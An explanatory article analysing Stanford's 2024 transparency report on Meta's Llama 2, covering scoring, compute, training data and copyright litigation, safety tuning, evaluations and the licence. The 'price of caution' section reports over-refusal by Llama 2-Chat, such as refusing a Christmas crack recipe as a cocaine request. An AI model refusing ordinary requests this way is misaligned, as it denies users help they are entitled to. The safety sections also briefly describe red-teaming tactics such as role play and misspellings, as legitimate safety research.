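# Meta's Llama 2 Transparency Report for the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index

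## What is the report, and how was it made?

Llama 2 is a family of large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it one fragment at a time. Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, released it on July 18, 2023. Meta (2023) announced that the models were free for research and commercial use and that the release included their weights, the numerical values set during training that determine a model's output. Anyone who has the weights can run a model on their own hardware and alter it. Meta did not release the text it used to train Llama 2.

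*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper of more than 70 pages that accompanied the release, describes three released sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (individual weights). Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but held it back because the team had lacked the time to red-team it sufficiently (attack it in search of harmful behaviour). Each released size comes as a base model and as Llama 2-Chat, which Meta trained further on human feedback to work as a conversational assistant.

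In May 2024, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published a transparency report on Llama 2. It has 100 entries, one for each yes-or-no question about how Meta built, tested and distributed the model. Most of the content comes from the 2023 Llama 2 paper. The report is one of 14 that CRFM collected for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT score AI developers on what they disclose. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that others build products on.) Llama 2 scored 60 out of 100, up from 54 in the first edition of the index in October 2023.

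### A hundred questions, one point each

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) calls its questions indicators and sorts them into three domains. The 32 upstream indicators cover the data, human labour, computing power and methods that went into the model. The 33 model indicators cover the finished model, including its size, architecture, capabilities, risks and mitigations, which are steps taken to make those risks less likely or less severe. The 35 downstream indicators cover distribution, usage policies, user data and effects on society.

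Every indicator carries the same weight. A developer earns one point for naming the kind of input its model accepts and one point for publishing the wages of the people who labelled its training data, though only the wages might embarrass it. Developers earn points for disclosing information, whatever it shows. A company that publishes alarming test results earns as much as one that publishes reassuring results, so a high total is not evidence that a model is safe.

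The scoring has no half points. The researchers describe it as "quite generous", and they usually rounded up when an answer seemed to deserve half a point. However, they strictly required developers to state information outright. To earn the "Hardware owner" point, for example, a developer must name the organisation that owns the machines used to train the model, even if it thinks the answer is obvious.

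Because the index requires explicit statements, a developer can earn a point by stating that it does *not* do something. OpenAI gained one point between the two editions, and the only change in its disclosures was an explanation that it had withdrawn its detector for machine-generated text because it was inaccurate, and so could not detect text written by GPT-4. Three developers (Microsoft, Mistral, and the group behind the StarCoder model) stated that they used no data workers from outside their own organisations, which helped to lift the average on the labour questions to 50%. Without those three, the average is 36%. Several developers with open weights, by contrast, lost points on mitigations because they never stated that they had applied none. There is a fair case for this rule, since readers learn more from an explicit "none" than from silence. But readers need the text of an entry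 to tell whether a developer earned the point for following a practice or for admitting that it does not.

### From searching to asking

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers, each on a single flagship model, using public information gathered under a fixed protocol. The researchers sent the companies their provisional scores before publication. All ten replied, and eight contested some of the results. Meta received the highest final score.

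The researchers were not satisfied with this procedure. Documents about a model are scattered across the internet, and they might have missed some. What they did find might relate only indirectly to an indicator, which left more to their judgment. The procedure also didn't prompt developers to add new information, and the search took a lot of work. For the 2024 index, also known as v1.1, the researchers therefore kept the 100 indicators and the thresholds for earning a point but asked the developers to supply the answers.

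The form of the answers came from *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), a proposal that most of the same team made early that year. They modeled it on the reports that social media and internet companies have issued since 2010, when Google first published figures on government requests to remove content. They thought those reports useful but flawed, because each platform chooses what to include. A platform can therefore report on what flatters it, and readers can't easily compare platforms. Bommasani and colleagues proposed that outsiders set one list of questions for all companies. They also advised developers to keep a field in the report even if they did not intend to fill it, so that readers could see the gap. This advice helps explain why so many entries in the Llama 2 report disclose nothing.

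The work then went through four stages.

Between December 2023 and January 2024, the team approached the leadership of 19 companies. Fourteen agreed to take part. Cohere and Inflection, which were both in the 2023 index, declined.

In February 2024 each of the 14 named its flagship model and submitted a report covering all 100 indicators.

In March, two researchers independently scored every combination of developer and indicator, 1,400 in all. They agreed on 85.3% and settled the other 206 by discussion. That is about 15 disagreements per developer between two members of the same team scoring the same text, which gives some idea of how much the standards leave to judgment.

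In April the team sent the developers their scores, and the developers contested them. This stage took several weeks, compared with two in 2023, and included emails and video meetings. A company could submit more information to earn a point it had missed. According to Stanford CRFM (2024), each developer then validated its report and approved it for release. The team had hoped to publish in April, but the index came out on May 21. SiliconANGLE's *Stanford HAI says generative AI model transparency is improving* (2024) covered it the same day.

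The published report on Llama 2 differs from the text Meta submitted because it went through a round of scoring and a round of negotiation. Meta then approved the final wording, but no one compared its statements with its internal records at any of the four stages.

### How to read an entry

Each entry gives the indicator's name, the question and the score, followed by five fields: disclosure, note, references, justification and new disclosure. In the entry for "Compute usage", an upstream indicator, the question is whether the developer discloses how much computation it needed to build the model.

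The score is 1 or 0, and it maklittle sense without the note, which sets out what a sufficient answer must contain. For compute, the main requirement is a figure in a suitable unit, usually the FLOP (one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication).

The disclosure field contains the developer's answer, the references list the documents that support it, and the justification explains the score. The answer for "Compute usage" can be traced to a table in the Llama 2 paper, where Touvron and colleagues report that training the 70-billion-parameter model took about 1.7 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour).

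The last field, new disclosure, is marked yes if the information was not public when work on the 2024 index began, and no otherwise. A figure that had been in Meta's paper since July 2023, for example, is marked no. A yes does not guarantee a point. Several companies disclosed new information and still scored 0 because it fell short of the standard in the note. AI21 Labs, for instance, was asked who had created its training data and gave a general description of who uses the internet. The researchers thought such information was still worth publishing, so the 2024 reports, unlike the 2023 index, show what a company disclosed even where it scored 0.

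### Who wrote it

The published report does not identify who wrote each field, so a reader has to infer it from the text. The researchers wrote the questions and notes for the 2023 index, before Meta had submitted anything, and they also assigned the scores. A reader would expect Meta to have written the disclosures and the scorers to have written the justifications.

Much of the report does not fit that division. Many entries that score a point have only the words "Not disclosed" in the disclosure field, and the point rests entirely on a justification that cites the Llama 2 paper. Read literally, these entries show that Meta declined to answer and still received the point. This is hard to reconcile with the procedure that Bommasani and colleagues describe in the 2024 index paper. They write that in 2023 they sometimes found material that satisfied an indicator even though the company did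 not think it did. The new method was supposed to rule that out by scoring a zero whenever a developer did not affirm that it met an indicator.

The scorers may have carried their old findings over into the new report, since they had graded the same model against the same 100 indicators half a year earlier and already knew the Llama 2 paper well. Or Meta may have pointed to the paper in its submission, in which case "Not disclosed" would mean only that the company had nothing to add to what was already public. The first explanation seems more likely, because one of the disclosures also looks like a scorer's work. It is for "Intentional harm evaluation", the indicator on whether the developer tested how far its model could help someone who means to do damage, for example by spreading disinformation. Instead of describing Meta's tests, the disclosure reads like an assessor's comment on them.

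None of this proves that Stanford wrote any particular line, and Meta was certainly involved. The researchers thank six people at Meta for their engagement, including Melanie Kambadur, a co-author of the Llama 2 paper, but add that the thanks do not imply endorsement. It is safest to assume that the report has more than one author, and that Meta approved the sentences in the disclosure field but did not necessarily write them. This matters for anyone who wants to quote the report as Meta's own account of its conduct.

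### Why Llama 2?

In 2023 the researchers picked Llama 2 as Meta's flagship. In 2024 they let the companies choose, partly to avoid disputes over whether they had picked the right model. Stanford CRFM's *Plans for v1.1 of the Foundation Model Transparency Index* asked each developer to designate its flagship as of February 2024, based on a combination of "greatest resource expenditure, most advanced capabilities, and greatest societal impact." Meta named Llama 2, and the 2024 index paper lists the 70-billion-parameter version. The size matters when checking an entry because Touvron and colleagues report many results separately for each model in the family.

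The researchers acknowledge that letting developers choose which model to report on has a weakness. They could not see enough of a company's operations to confirm that it had nominated its most significant model, and a developer might nominate the model it had documented best. This is less of a concern for Meta, because the researchers had chosen the same model themselves the year before. Meta's choice also made it possible to compare the two editions directly. Of the eight developers in both, only Meta, OpenAI and AI21 Labs were assessed on the same model each time.

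By the time the report came out, Llama 2 was no longer Meta's best model. On April 18, 2024, while the developers were still contesting their scores, Meta (2024) released the first two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and called them "a major leap over Llama 2." The report appeared 33 days later, in May, so it described the previous generation in detail. Meta had still followed the rule, because Llama 3 was not yet available in February.

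Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text), seven times as much data as it had used for Llama 2. It also changed how it filtered the data, fine-tuned the models and tested their safety. The report's entries on all these subjects therefore apply only to Llama 2. They still had some practical value after Llama 3 came out in April, because people who had downloaded the older weights could keep using them. A report on Llama 3 would have been much harder to fill in then, because Meta had not yet published a research paper on the new models and had promised one only for the coming months.

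## What does it reveal about Llama 2's data, labour and compute?

Meta earned 15 of the 32 points in the upstream domain, or 47%. Bommasani and colleagues report an average of 46% for all 14 developers, the lowest average of the three domains.

| Upstream subject | Points earned | Points available |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 4 | 10 |
| Data labour | 2 | 7 |
| Data access | 0 | 2 |
| Compute | 5 | 7 |
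| Methods | 3 | 4 |
| Data mitigations | 1 | 2 |

Meta scored 8 of 11 points on compute and methods, but only 7 of 21 on the data and the people who prepared it. The compute entries contain enough numbers for an outsider to check them.

### Checking the compute figures

The report puts the computation used to train Llama 2 at about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the energy at 688 megawatt-hours. Both figures follow from the GPU-hour table in the Llama 2 paper, which gives 1,720,320 GPU-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model. The chips were Nvidia A100s, which can perform at most about 312 trillion FLOP per second in the number format commonly used for training. So:

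1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 trillion FLOP per second ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This figure is an upper bound because it assumes that every chip ran at top speed throughout. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for results from other chips.

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, regardless of hardware. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for six in all. For Llama 2, that gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 43% of the report's figure.

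Training at 43% of top speed is plausible. In a post about its research computing cluster, Meta (2023) said it had trained the largest first-generation Llama model, with 65 billion parameters, at 380 tokens per second on each A100. By the same rule of six, that is 148 trillion FLOP per second, a little under half the chip's maximum. The true figure for Llama 2 is therefore probably close to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the report overstates it by a factor of about 2.3. Neither number includes fine-tuning, because the GPU-hours cover only pretraining, the initial training on a large mass of text.

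The energy figure comes from multiplying the same GPU-hours by 400 watts, and here the error could go either way. The 400 watts is the most that each chip could draw, and actual use depends on how hard the chip is working. But Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out networking, the rest of the servers and the cooling of the data centre. (Their caption describes the power figures as adjusted for efficiency, yet 400 watts is simply the chips' power cap, so it is hard to see what they adjusted.)

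The report's carbon figure, 539 tonnes of CO₂, has a different scope because it covers all four models that Meta trained. In the table below, the GPU-hours, watts and CO₂ come from Touvron and colleagues, and the other columns come from the calculations above.

| Model size | GPU-hours | Watts per GPU | Energy (MWh) | CO₂ (tonnes) | FLOP at top speed | FLOP by rule of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
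| 7 billion | 184,320 | 400 | 74 | 31 | 2.1 × 10²³ | 0.8 × 10²³ |
| 13 billion | 368,640 | 400 | 147 | 62 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| 34 billion | 1,038,336 | 350 | 363 | 154 | 11.7 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²³ |
| 70 billion | 1,720,320 | 400 | 688 | 291 | 19.3 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| All four | 3,311,616 | | 1,273 | 539 | 37.2 × 10²³ | 14.9 × 10²³ |

The report's carbon and energy figures are each defensible, but they cover different sets of models. The 539 tonnes of CO₂ include 291 from the 70-billion-parameter model and 154 from the unreleased 34-billion-parameter model, while the energy figure covers only the 70-billion-parameter model. Dividing total carbon by energy therefore gives 0.78 kilograms of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, nearly twice the figure of about 0.42 that Meta assumed. Meta also states that its sustainability programme offset all 539 tonnes, which does not change how much the training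 emitted.

### Sixteen thousand GPUs?

For hardware, the report gives "16,000 A100s" and cites the same Meta post. That is the number of GPUs in the whole Research SuperCluster, which Meta's research teams share. The post came out in May 2023, two months before Llama 2, and does not mention the model.

If Meta had used all 16,000 chips, the 70-billion-parameter run would have taken 108 hours, or about four and a half days. Using them all is possible in principle but very unlikely. Meta trained its earlier 65-billion-parameter model on 2,048 of the chips over 21 days, and describes a cluster that runs many projects at once.

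The GPU-hour table gives a clue to the real number of chips. All four totals divide exactly by 2,048, which would be a strange coincidence if Meta had used an unrelated number. On 2,048 chips, the 70-billion-parameter run would have taken exactly 840 hours, or 35 days. Using 1,024 chips for 70 days would fit just as well, so this isn't proof, but either number is far more believable than 16,000.

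The cluster seems to be the right one, at least in part. Touvron and colleagues write that they used both the Research SuperCluster, where each chip could draw up to 400 watts, and Meta's production clusters, where the limit was 350. Their table lists 350 watts only for the 34-billion-parameter model, which suggests that Meta trained the three released sizes on the research cluster. In a later post on its infrastructure, Meta (2024) confirmed that the research cluster had played an important role in developing Llama 2, but again gave no chip count for the run.

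The index requires the hardware to be specific to the model, and a developer that discloses only what it generally uses should not get the point. "16,000 A100s" does not meet that standard because it describes only the hardware Meta owned.

### Methods, and the people behind them

The four methods indicators cover the stages of training, the objective of each stage, the core software and any other dependencies. Meta earned three of the four points, and the Llama 2 paper is unusually informative about the stages and objectives.

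After pretraining, Meta fine-tuned the model on 27,540 example conversations, mostly to teach it the style of an assistant. In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators wrote a prompt and chose the better of two answers from different versions of the model. They also rated how much better it was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure.

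Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons and used them to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A reward model reads an answer and gives it a score, r. Its training minimises this quantity:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected answer's. The term m is a margin that Meta set higher when the annotator's preference was strong. Meta could then use the reward models in place of the annotators to score far more answers than people could read. It used those scores to train five successive versions of the chat model, as new comparisons arrived in weekly batches.

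Llama 2-Chat depends heavily on human judgment, but Meta scored only two of the seven points (29%) for describing the people who supplied it. That is below the average even when the three developers that used no outside data workers are excluded. Meta disclosed the instructions it gave annotators, such as to focus on adversarial prompts when writing for safety, but not who employed them or what they were paid.

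The omission matters more for safety work than for a task like writing poems. In 35% of the safety comparisons both answers were unsafe, and in another 18% one was, so annotators read at least one unsafe answer in more than half of them. They also had to invent the hostile prompts. Several of the labour indicators exist because of work like this, and they cover protections for workers as well as pay.

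Touvron and colleagues also report that model quality was "markedly different" depending on which annotation company supplied the data, but they do not name the companies. People trying to reproduce Llama 2-Chat would want to know which vendors did well, and people interested in the workers would also want the names.

### Two trillion tokens of what?

The most concrete fact about the training data is its size, 2 trillion tokens. Meta deliberately over-represented the sources it considered most factual, so this training total may count some documents more than once and exceed the amount of distinct text Meta collected.

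Meta also disclosed that it had done no additional filtering for harmful content, which counts as an answer under the index's rules. Touvron and colleagues say they made this choice because a model trained on hateful text is more useful for recognising it, and because aggressive filtering can accidentally remove text about minority groups. They therefore recommend safety tuning the base models before deployment.

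It is less clear what "additional" means here. Elsewhere, the paper describes "more robust data cleaning" than for Llama 1 and an effort to exclude sites known to hold a lot of personal information about private individuals. Both steps remove text, so Meta probably filtered for quality and privacy but not for toxicity, although the paper does not put it that way. Excluding those sites is also the obvious basis for Meta's one point out of two on the data mitigation indicators, which cover privacy and copyright. The paper's section on pretraining data describes no equivalent step for copyright.

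Meta disclosed very little about its data sources. The Llama 2 paper describes the data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources", with none from Meta's own products or services, but does not list the sources. The report does not cover who created the text, how much of it was under copyright or what licences applied. Meta was not unusual in this, as Bommasani and colleagues found in 2023 that none of the ten companies they assessed earned a point for data creators, copyright status or licences.

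Meta had been more open only a few months earlier, when its February 2023 paper on Llama 1 listed the data sources and their proportions. Authors sued Meta in 2023 over its use of their books, so when it answered the index's questions in February 2024, it was also facing questions about copyright in court. Meta has not said that the lawsuit explains its silence, but the suit gave it an obvious reason to say little.

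Meta earned neither of the two points for data access, which go to developers that let outsiders search or download the training data. Even people who had downloaded the weights could not look up whether a given book or website had gone into Llama 2.

### What came out in court

The lawsuit, *Kadrey v. Meta*, has since provided some of the missing information. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) sets out facts that the two sides mostly did not dispute. About two-thirds of the data for Llama 1 and Llama 2 came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects copies of web pages. The rest came from sources including Wikipedia, the code-hosting site GitHub, the research archive ArXiv, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and two collections of books, Project Gutenberg and Books3.

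Van der Sar's *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset* describes Books3, the most important dataset on that list, as nearly 200,000 books taken from Bibliotik, a private site for sharing pirated files. Anyone could download Books3 for a time, so Meta's phrase "publicly available sources" was accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it whether Meta had permission to use the books.

The court's order is good evidence that Books3 was used to train Llama 2, but weaker evidence about the proportions of the training data. Its description probably doesn't give Llama 2's exact mix, because it covers two models at once and its list closely matches what Meta had already published about Llama 1, whereas the Llama 2 paper describes a new mix, weighted differently.

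Much of the publicity around the case concerns other collections, known as shadow libraries, which offer books and papers for free regardless of copyright. Meta downloaded one of them, Library Genesis (LibGen), in October 2022 to see whether its books would be useful for training. It still hoped to license books then, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. In spring 2023, after licensing talks failed and the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the LibGen copies instead.

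LibGen probably entered Meta's training data with a later model than Llama 2, most likely Llama 3. The dates leave open its use in Llama 2, which came out in July 2023, and the court order does not match the LibGen books to a particular Llama model. However, the judge, Vince Chhabria, wrote that Books3 was the only source for Llama 1 and 2 that contained the disputed works. He would be unlikely to write that if Meta had also used LibGen, which is full of commercially published books. Anna's Archive, a larger compilation of shadow libraries, cannot have gone into Llama 2, because Meta downloaded it in early 2024.

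According to a separate discovery order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Meta made a broader admission that the data for its Llama models included text from published, commercially available versions of copyrighted works. It still formally denied the authors' request, saying it did not know whether the text matched the copies deposited with the US Copyright Office. The admission does not distinguish between Llama models.

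None of this established that Meta had broken the law. In June 2025, Chhabria ruled that, on the evidence before him, training on the thirteen authors' books was fair use, an exception to copyright. He added that the authors had made the wrong arguments and that such training would be illegal in many circumstances. He left open their claim that Meta had distributed books while downloading them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users can upload pieces of a file to one another. According to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the authors asked in June 2026 for permission to appeal the fair-use ruling, and Meta opposed this.

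More may still come out about Llama 2's sources. Van der Sar reports that, according to rightsholders, former Meta researcher Stephen Roller testified that he had downloaded Books3 through BitTorrent, an account Meta disputes. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026), a magistrate judge ordered Meta in October 2026 to name everyone who decided to download LibGen and Anna's Archive and to explain how it had acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it later deleted. Meta could have disclosed what is now known about Llama 2's sources in two sentences of a voluntary report, but it took a lawsuit and two years for the information to come out.

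### Will European law require an answer?

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, two years after Llama 2's release, but providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were already on the EU market. Meta should therefore owe a summary for Llama 2 by then, though it is less clear what would happen if it withdrew the model first. The Act exempts some open-source models from other documentation requirements, but not from this one, so Llama 2's open weights do not exempt Meta.

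As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a text-generating model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 are above that threshold. The rule of six puts the 7-billion-parameter version just below it, at 0.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That estimate rises to 2.1 × 10²³ if one assumes, as the report does for the larger model, that the chips always ran at top speed.

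Even a complete summary would be fairly coarse. The Act requires providers to name the main collections of data and describe the rest in narrative form, but not to list individual works, so Meta could comply by naming Books3 without listing the books in it. The Commission also allows providers of older models to leave gaps where they cannot recover the information without disproportionate effort, as long as they explain the gaps.

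## What does it say about Llama 2's risks, safeguards and use?

Meta earned 25 of the 33 points (76%) for the model itself, compared with the 61% average that Bommasani and colleagues report. It got full marks on the 14 indicators for basic facts about the model, access to it and its capabilities. It lost two points each on risks (5 of 7), mitigations (3 of 5) and trustworthiness (0 of 2), and one each on limitations (2 of 3) and inference (1 of 2), which covers the time and computing power needed to run the model.

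Three out of five on mitigations was a good result by the standards of 2024. The average was 31%, and only IBM scored higher.

### Three ways to make a chat model safer

The report lists three mitigations: supervised safety fine-tuning, safety reinforcement learning from human feedback, and safety context distillation. Meta applied them only to Llama 2-Chat, so people who download a base model don't get them.

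For supervised safety fine-tuning, annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, then wrote the answers the model should give, and Meta trained the model on these examples. Meta gave the annotators three broad risk categories: crime, hateful or harmful behaviour (including self-harm), and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. It also suggested tactics, such as role play, false premises and misspelling. A good answer dealt first with any immediate danger, then explained the risks and added useful information where possible. Meta stopped after a few thousand examples because the model was often writing more detailed safe answers than the average annotator.

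From then on Meta relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators still wrote hostile prompts, but now they picked the safest of several answers. Since the helpfulness and safety reward models could disagree about an answer, Meta needed a rule for combining their scores, and it gave priority to safety:

score = safety score, if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15

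score = helpfulness score, otherwise

On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers that fell below 0.15 really were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of all the unsafe answers. The tags on risky prompts therefore mattered a good deal. Meta rescaled the score and subtracted a penalty:

reward = rescaled score − β × D

D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those it gave at the start of this stage, and β sets how heavily to penalize that drift. For the 70-billion-parameter model, β was 0.005. Without such a penalty, a model can learn to produce text that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

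Safety context distillation relies on the fact that a model answers more safely when instructed to. Meta put a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a hostile prompt, collected the answer, and trained the model to give the same answer without the line. For some prompts, the added text also included the type of risk and a template for the reply.

Distillation sometimes made answers worse. In one test, the model was asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are fat and lazy. Without distillation, the model explained that the symbol came from a cartoon by Thomas Nast. With it, the model warned against political stereotyping and never mentioned the cartoon. Meta therefore kept a distilled answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original.

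### The price of caution

Meta also tested how the amount of safety training data affected the model's safety and helpfulness. It kept the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and trained six versions of the model with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. Safety scores rose with each increase, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

These scores are weak evidence on their own because they came from reward models that Meta had trained on the same kind of human judgments as the chat model. In a separate count, however, wrongful refusals rose from 0.006% to 0.05% on ordinary prompts, and from 15% to 27% on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous. For example, the fully trained model refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, because it treated the request as one about cocaine.

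Touvron and colleagues list this excessive caution as one of the model's limitations, along with invented facts and weak performance in languages other than English. Nearly 90% of the pretraining data was in English, and German, the next most common human language, made up 0.17%.

### What the tests found

Meta tested the models in 2023 and compared them with rivals of that time, including the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the rankings are now only of historical interest. The test design still matters for understanding the index scores.

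TruthfulQA has 817 questions that can lead people to repeat common misconceptions. Meta used two fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 to judge whether each answer was both true and informative. ToxiGen has sentences about 13 minority groups, and a classifier checks whether the model's continuation is toxic. The table gives the percentage of answers that are both true and informative (higher is better) and the percentage of continuations that are toxic (lower is better).

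| Model | TruthfulQA, base | TruthfulQA, chat | ToxiGen, base | ToxiGen, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 33.29 | 57.04 | 21.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 41.86 | 62.18 | 26.10 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2, 34 billion | 43.45 | 67.20 | 21.19 | 0.02 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 50.18 | 64.14 | 24.60 | 0.01 |
| ChatGPT | | 78.46 | | 0.20 |

Fine-tuning all but eliminated toxic output on ToxiGen. It also made the models more truthful, though they remained well behind ChatGPT.

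BOLD tests for bias by giving the model the openings of 23,679 sentences from English Wikipedia and measuring how positive its continuations are, on a scale from −1 to 1. Touvron and colleagues emphasise that fine-tuning made the text more positive about many groups, but the gaps between groups are a better guide to bias. These gaps also narrowed for the 70-billion-parameter model. The difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups fell from 0.24 to 0.11, and the difference between actresses and actors fell from 0.16 to 0.05.

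In a harder test, Meta had people rate the models' answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, roughly a third of them in conversations of several turns. Three people rated each answer from 1 (a severe safety violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful), and an answer counted as a violation if at least two of them gave it a 1 or 2. About 4% of the 34-billion-parameter chat model's answers were violations, even though almost none of its ToxiGen output was toxic. Falcon, an open model from Abu Dhabi, had a similar violation rate, partly because its short answers left little room for unsafe content. The test favored Meta's models because the prompts followed the same risk categories that Meta had used in training.

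Meta had more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights, try to make the models produce unsafe output. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of successful prompts per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing. On average, each new model rejected 90% of the prompts that had worked on the previous one. The testers sought unsafe output only in English, though they also used prompts in other languages.

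### Did Meta deserve the points it lost?

Three of the zeros in the report come with reasons that a reader can check against the Llama 2 paper.

Meta scored 0 on intentional harm because it did not break down its safety results by type of misuse. To earn this point, a developer must publish precise measurements of risks such as fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and weapons design. Without it, Meta could not earn the related point for a test that outsiders can reproduce.

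The reason given for the zero is only partly right. Touvron and colleagues chart violation rates for each of three risk categories, one of which is "illicit and criminal activities". But this category puts terrorism together with theft, and its sample prompts include a letter from a father to his son about evading tax. The chart doesn't show how readily the model would write disinformation. Meta also tested whether the models could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but reported only that its findings were "marginal and were mitigated", with no figures. The zero is therefore reasonable for the gravest kinds of misuse, but harsh if illegal use in general counts as intentional harm, which the index's definition allows. A better argument for the zero is that the raters judged whether an answer broke Meta's rules, not how much it would have helped a criminal.

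The refusal on trustworthiness is more convincing. Meta presented TruthfulQA as a safety test, but the scorers treated it as a test of capability. In the index, trustworthiness includes robustness, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and explainability. TruthfulQA measures how many answers are good, not whether the model gives the same answer to a reworded question or is less confident when it is wrong. The definition also mentions reliability, which is loose enough that Meta could have argued that TruthfulQA counts. The Llama 2 paper discusses calibration, but only for the reward models.

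The weakest of the three refusals to award a point is on mitigations, where Meta lost the point because outsiders could not reproduce its tests. To do so, an outsider needs either the test data or a description good enough to build similar data. By that standard, the refusal is justified for the human ratings, since Meta published only a few of the 2,000 prompts, and for the separate effect of each mitigation, since Meta did not release the intermediate models or the reward models.

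But anyone could download the base and chat models, run both on ToxiGen with Meta's published sampling settings, and check whether toxicity fell from about 25% to almost nothing. The scorers accepted that outsiders could reproduce Meta's tests of unintentional harm, which used the same public dataset. It seems that ToxiGen should also count as a reproducible test of the training that reduced the risk, unless the indicator requires a separate test of each mitigation.

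The scorers were more generous about third-party evaluation of risks. For this, the report cites Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), a benchmark that "focuses only on capabilities", according to its announcement. Stanford CRFM's safety benchmark, *HELM Safety* (2024), came out six months after the report.

### What the licence allows

Meta did less well on what happens after release, earning 20 of the 35 downstream points (57%), compared with an average of 65%. It scored 5 of 7 on distribution and 11 of 13 on a group of smaller subjects, including documentation and user data protection. It lost most of its points on usage policy, where it scored 2 of 5, feedback (1 of 3) and impact (1 of 7).

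Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, people may use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, including for business. But a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 2's release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse for any reason. A company that passed 700 million users later would not need one. Licensees may not use Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model, and anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama 2 infringes their intellectual property loses the licence.

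Developers who build on the model also get a *Responsible Use Guide* and sample code for filtering the model's inputs and outputs. These matter most to people who start from a base model.

The report's entry on permitted and prohibited uses cites the privacy terms of Azure, the Microsoft cloud service through which customers can run Llama 2. Privacy terms deal with customers' data, so they are a poor guide to what people may do with the model. The reference may have been meant for one of the entries on user data.

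Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which the licence makes binding, lists the prohibited uses. It bans breaking the law or violating other people's rights, activities that risk death or injury, deception, and failing to tell users about known dangers of a product. More specific bans under these headings include malware, military uses, running critical infrastructure, fake reviews and presenting the model's output as human writing. Meta deserved credit for disclosing these prohibitions, but the report's reference does not lead readers to them.

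Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and found that Meta's, unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's, did not prohibit political campaigning. It also did not broadly prohibit sexual content, so a company that fine-tuned Llama 2 into a sexual chatbot might not be breaking the rules. Klyman notes that the risk categories in Meta's safety training closely match the policy. Llama 2-Chat therefore tends to refuse much of what the licence prohibits, though fine-tuning can remove that behaviour.

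### Meta cannot see what people do with it

One of the report's new disclosures is that people who download Llama 2 do not send usage data to Meta. This is easy to believe, because the weights are files that run on the user's own machines. A hospital or law firm can therefore use the model without showing Meta its prompts. It also means that Meta cannot watch for misuse as a company can when every request passes through its own servers.

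Meta does have some information about who downloads the model. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, people have to give Meta their contact details before they get access. But the licence lets them pass copies on, so any list Meta keeps will be incomplete, and it will not show what people did with the model. The statement also leaves out people who use Llama 2 through a cloud provider. The provider might be able to detect misuse, but Klyman found that developers often do not make clear whether such companies have to enforce the original policy.

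The lack of data only partly explains Meta's score of one point out of seven for impact, which includes the industries and countries where people use the model. OpenAI and Anthropic run their flagship models on servers where they can monitor use, and each also earned one point. No developer earned more than two.

Meta scored 2 out of 5 on usage policy, the joint lowest score. The indicators cover whether a developer states who may use its model and for what, how it enforces its rules, whether it explains its decisions to users and whether they can appeal. Releasing open weights, which people can run out of the developer's sight, doesn't excuse Meta's score, because Microsoft and the group behind StarCoder also released open weights and earned all five points. Meta could probably have gained points by stating what it does about violations, even if it does very little.

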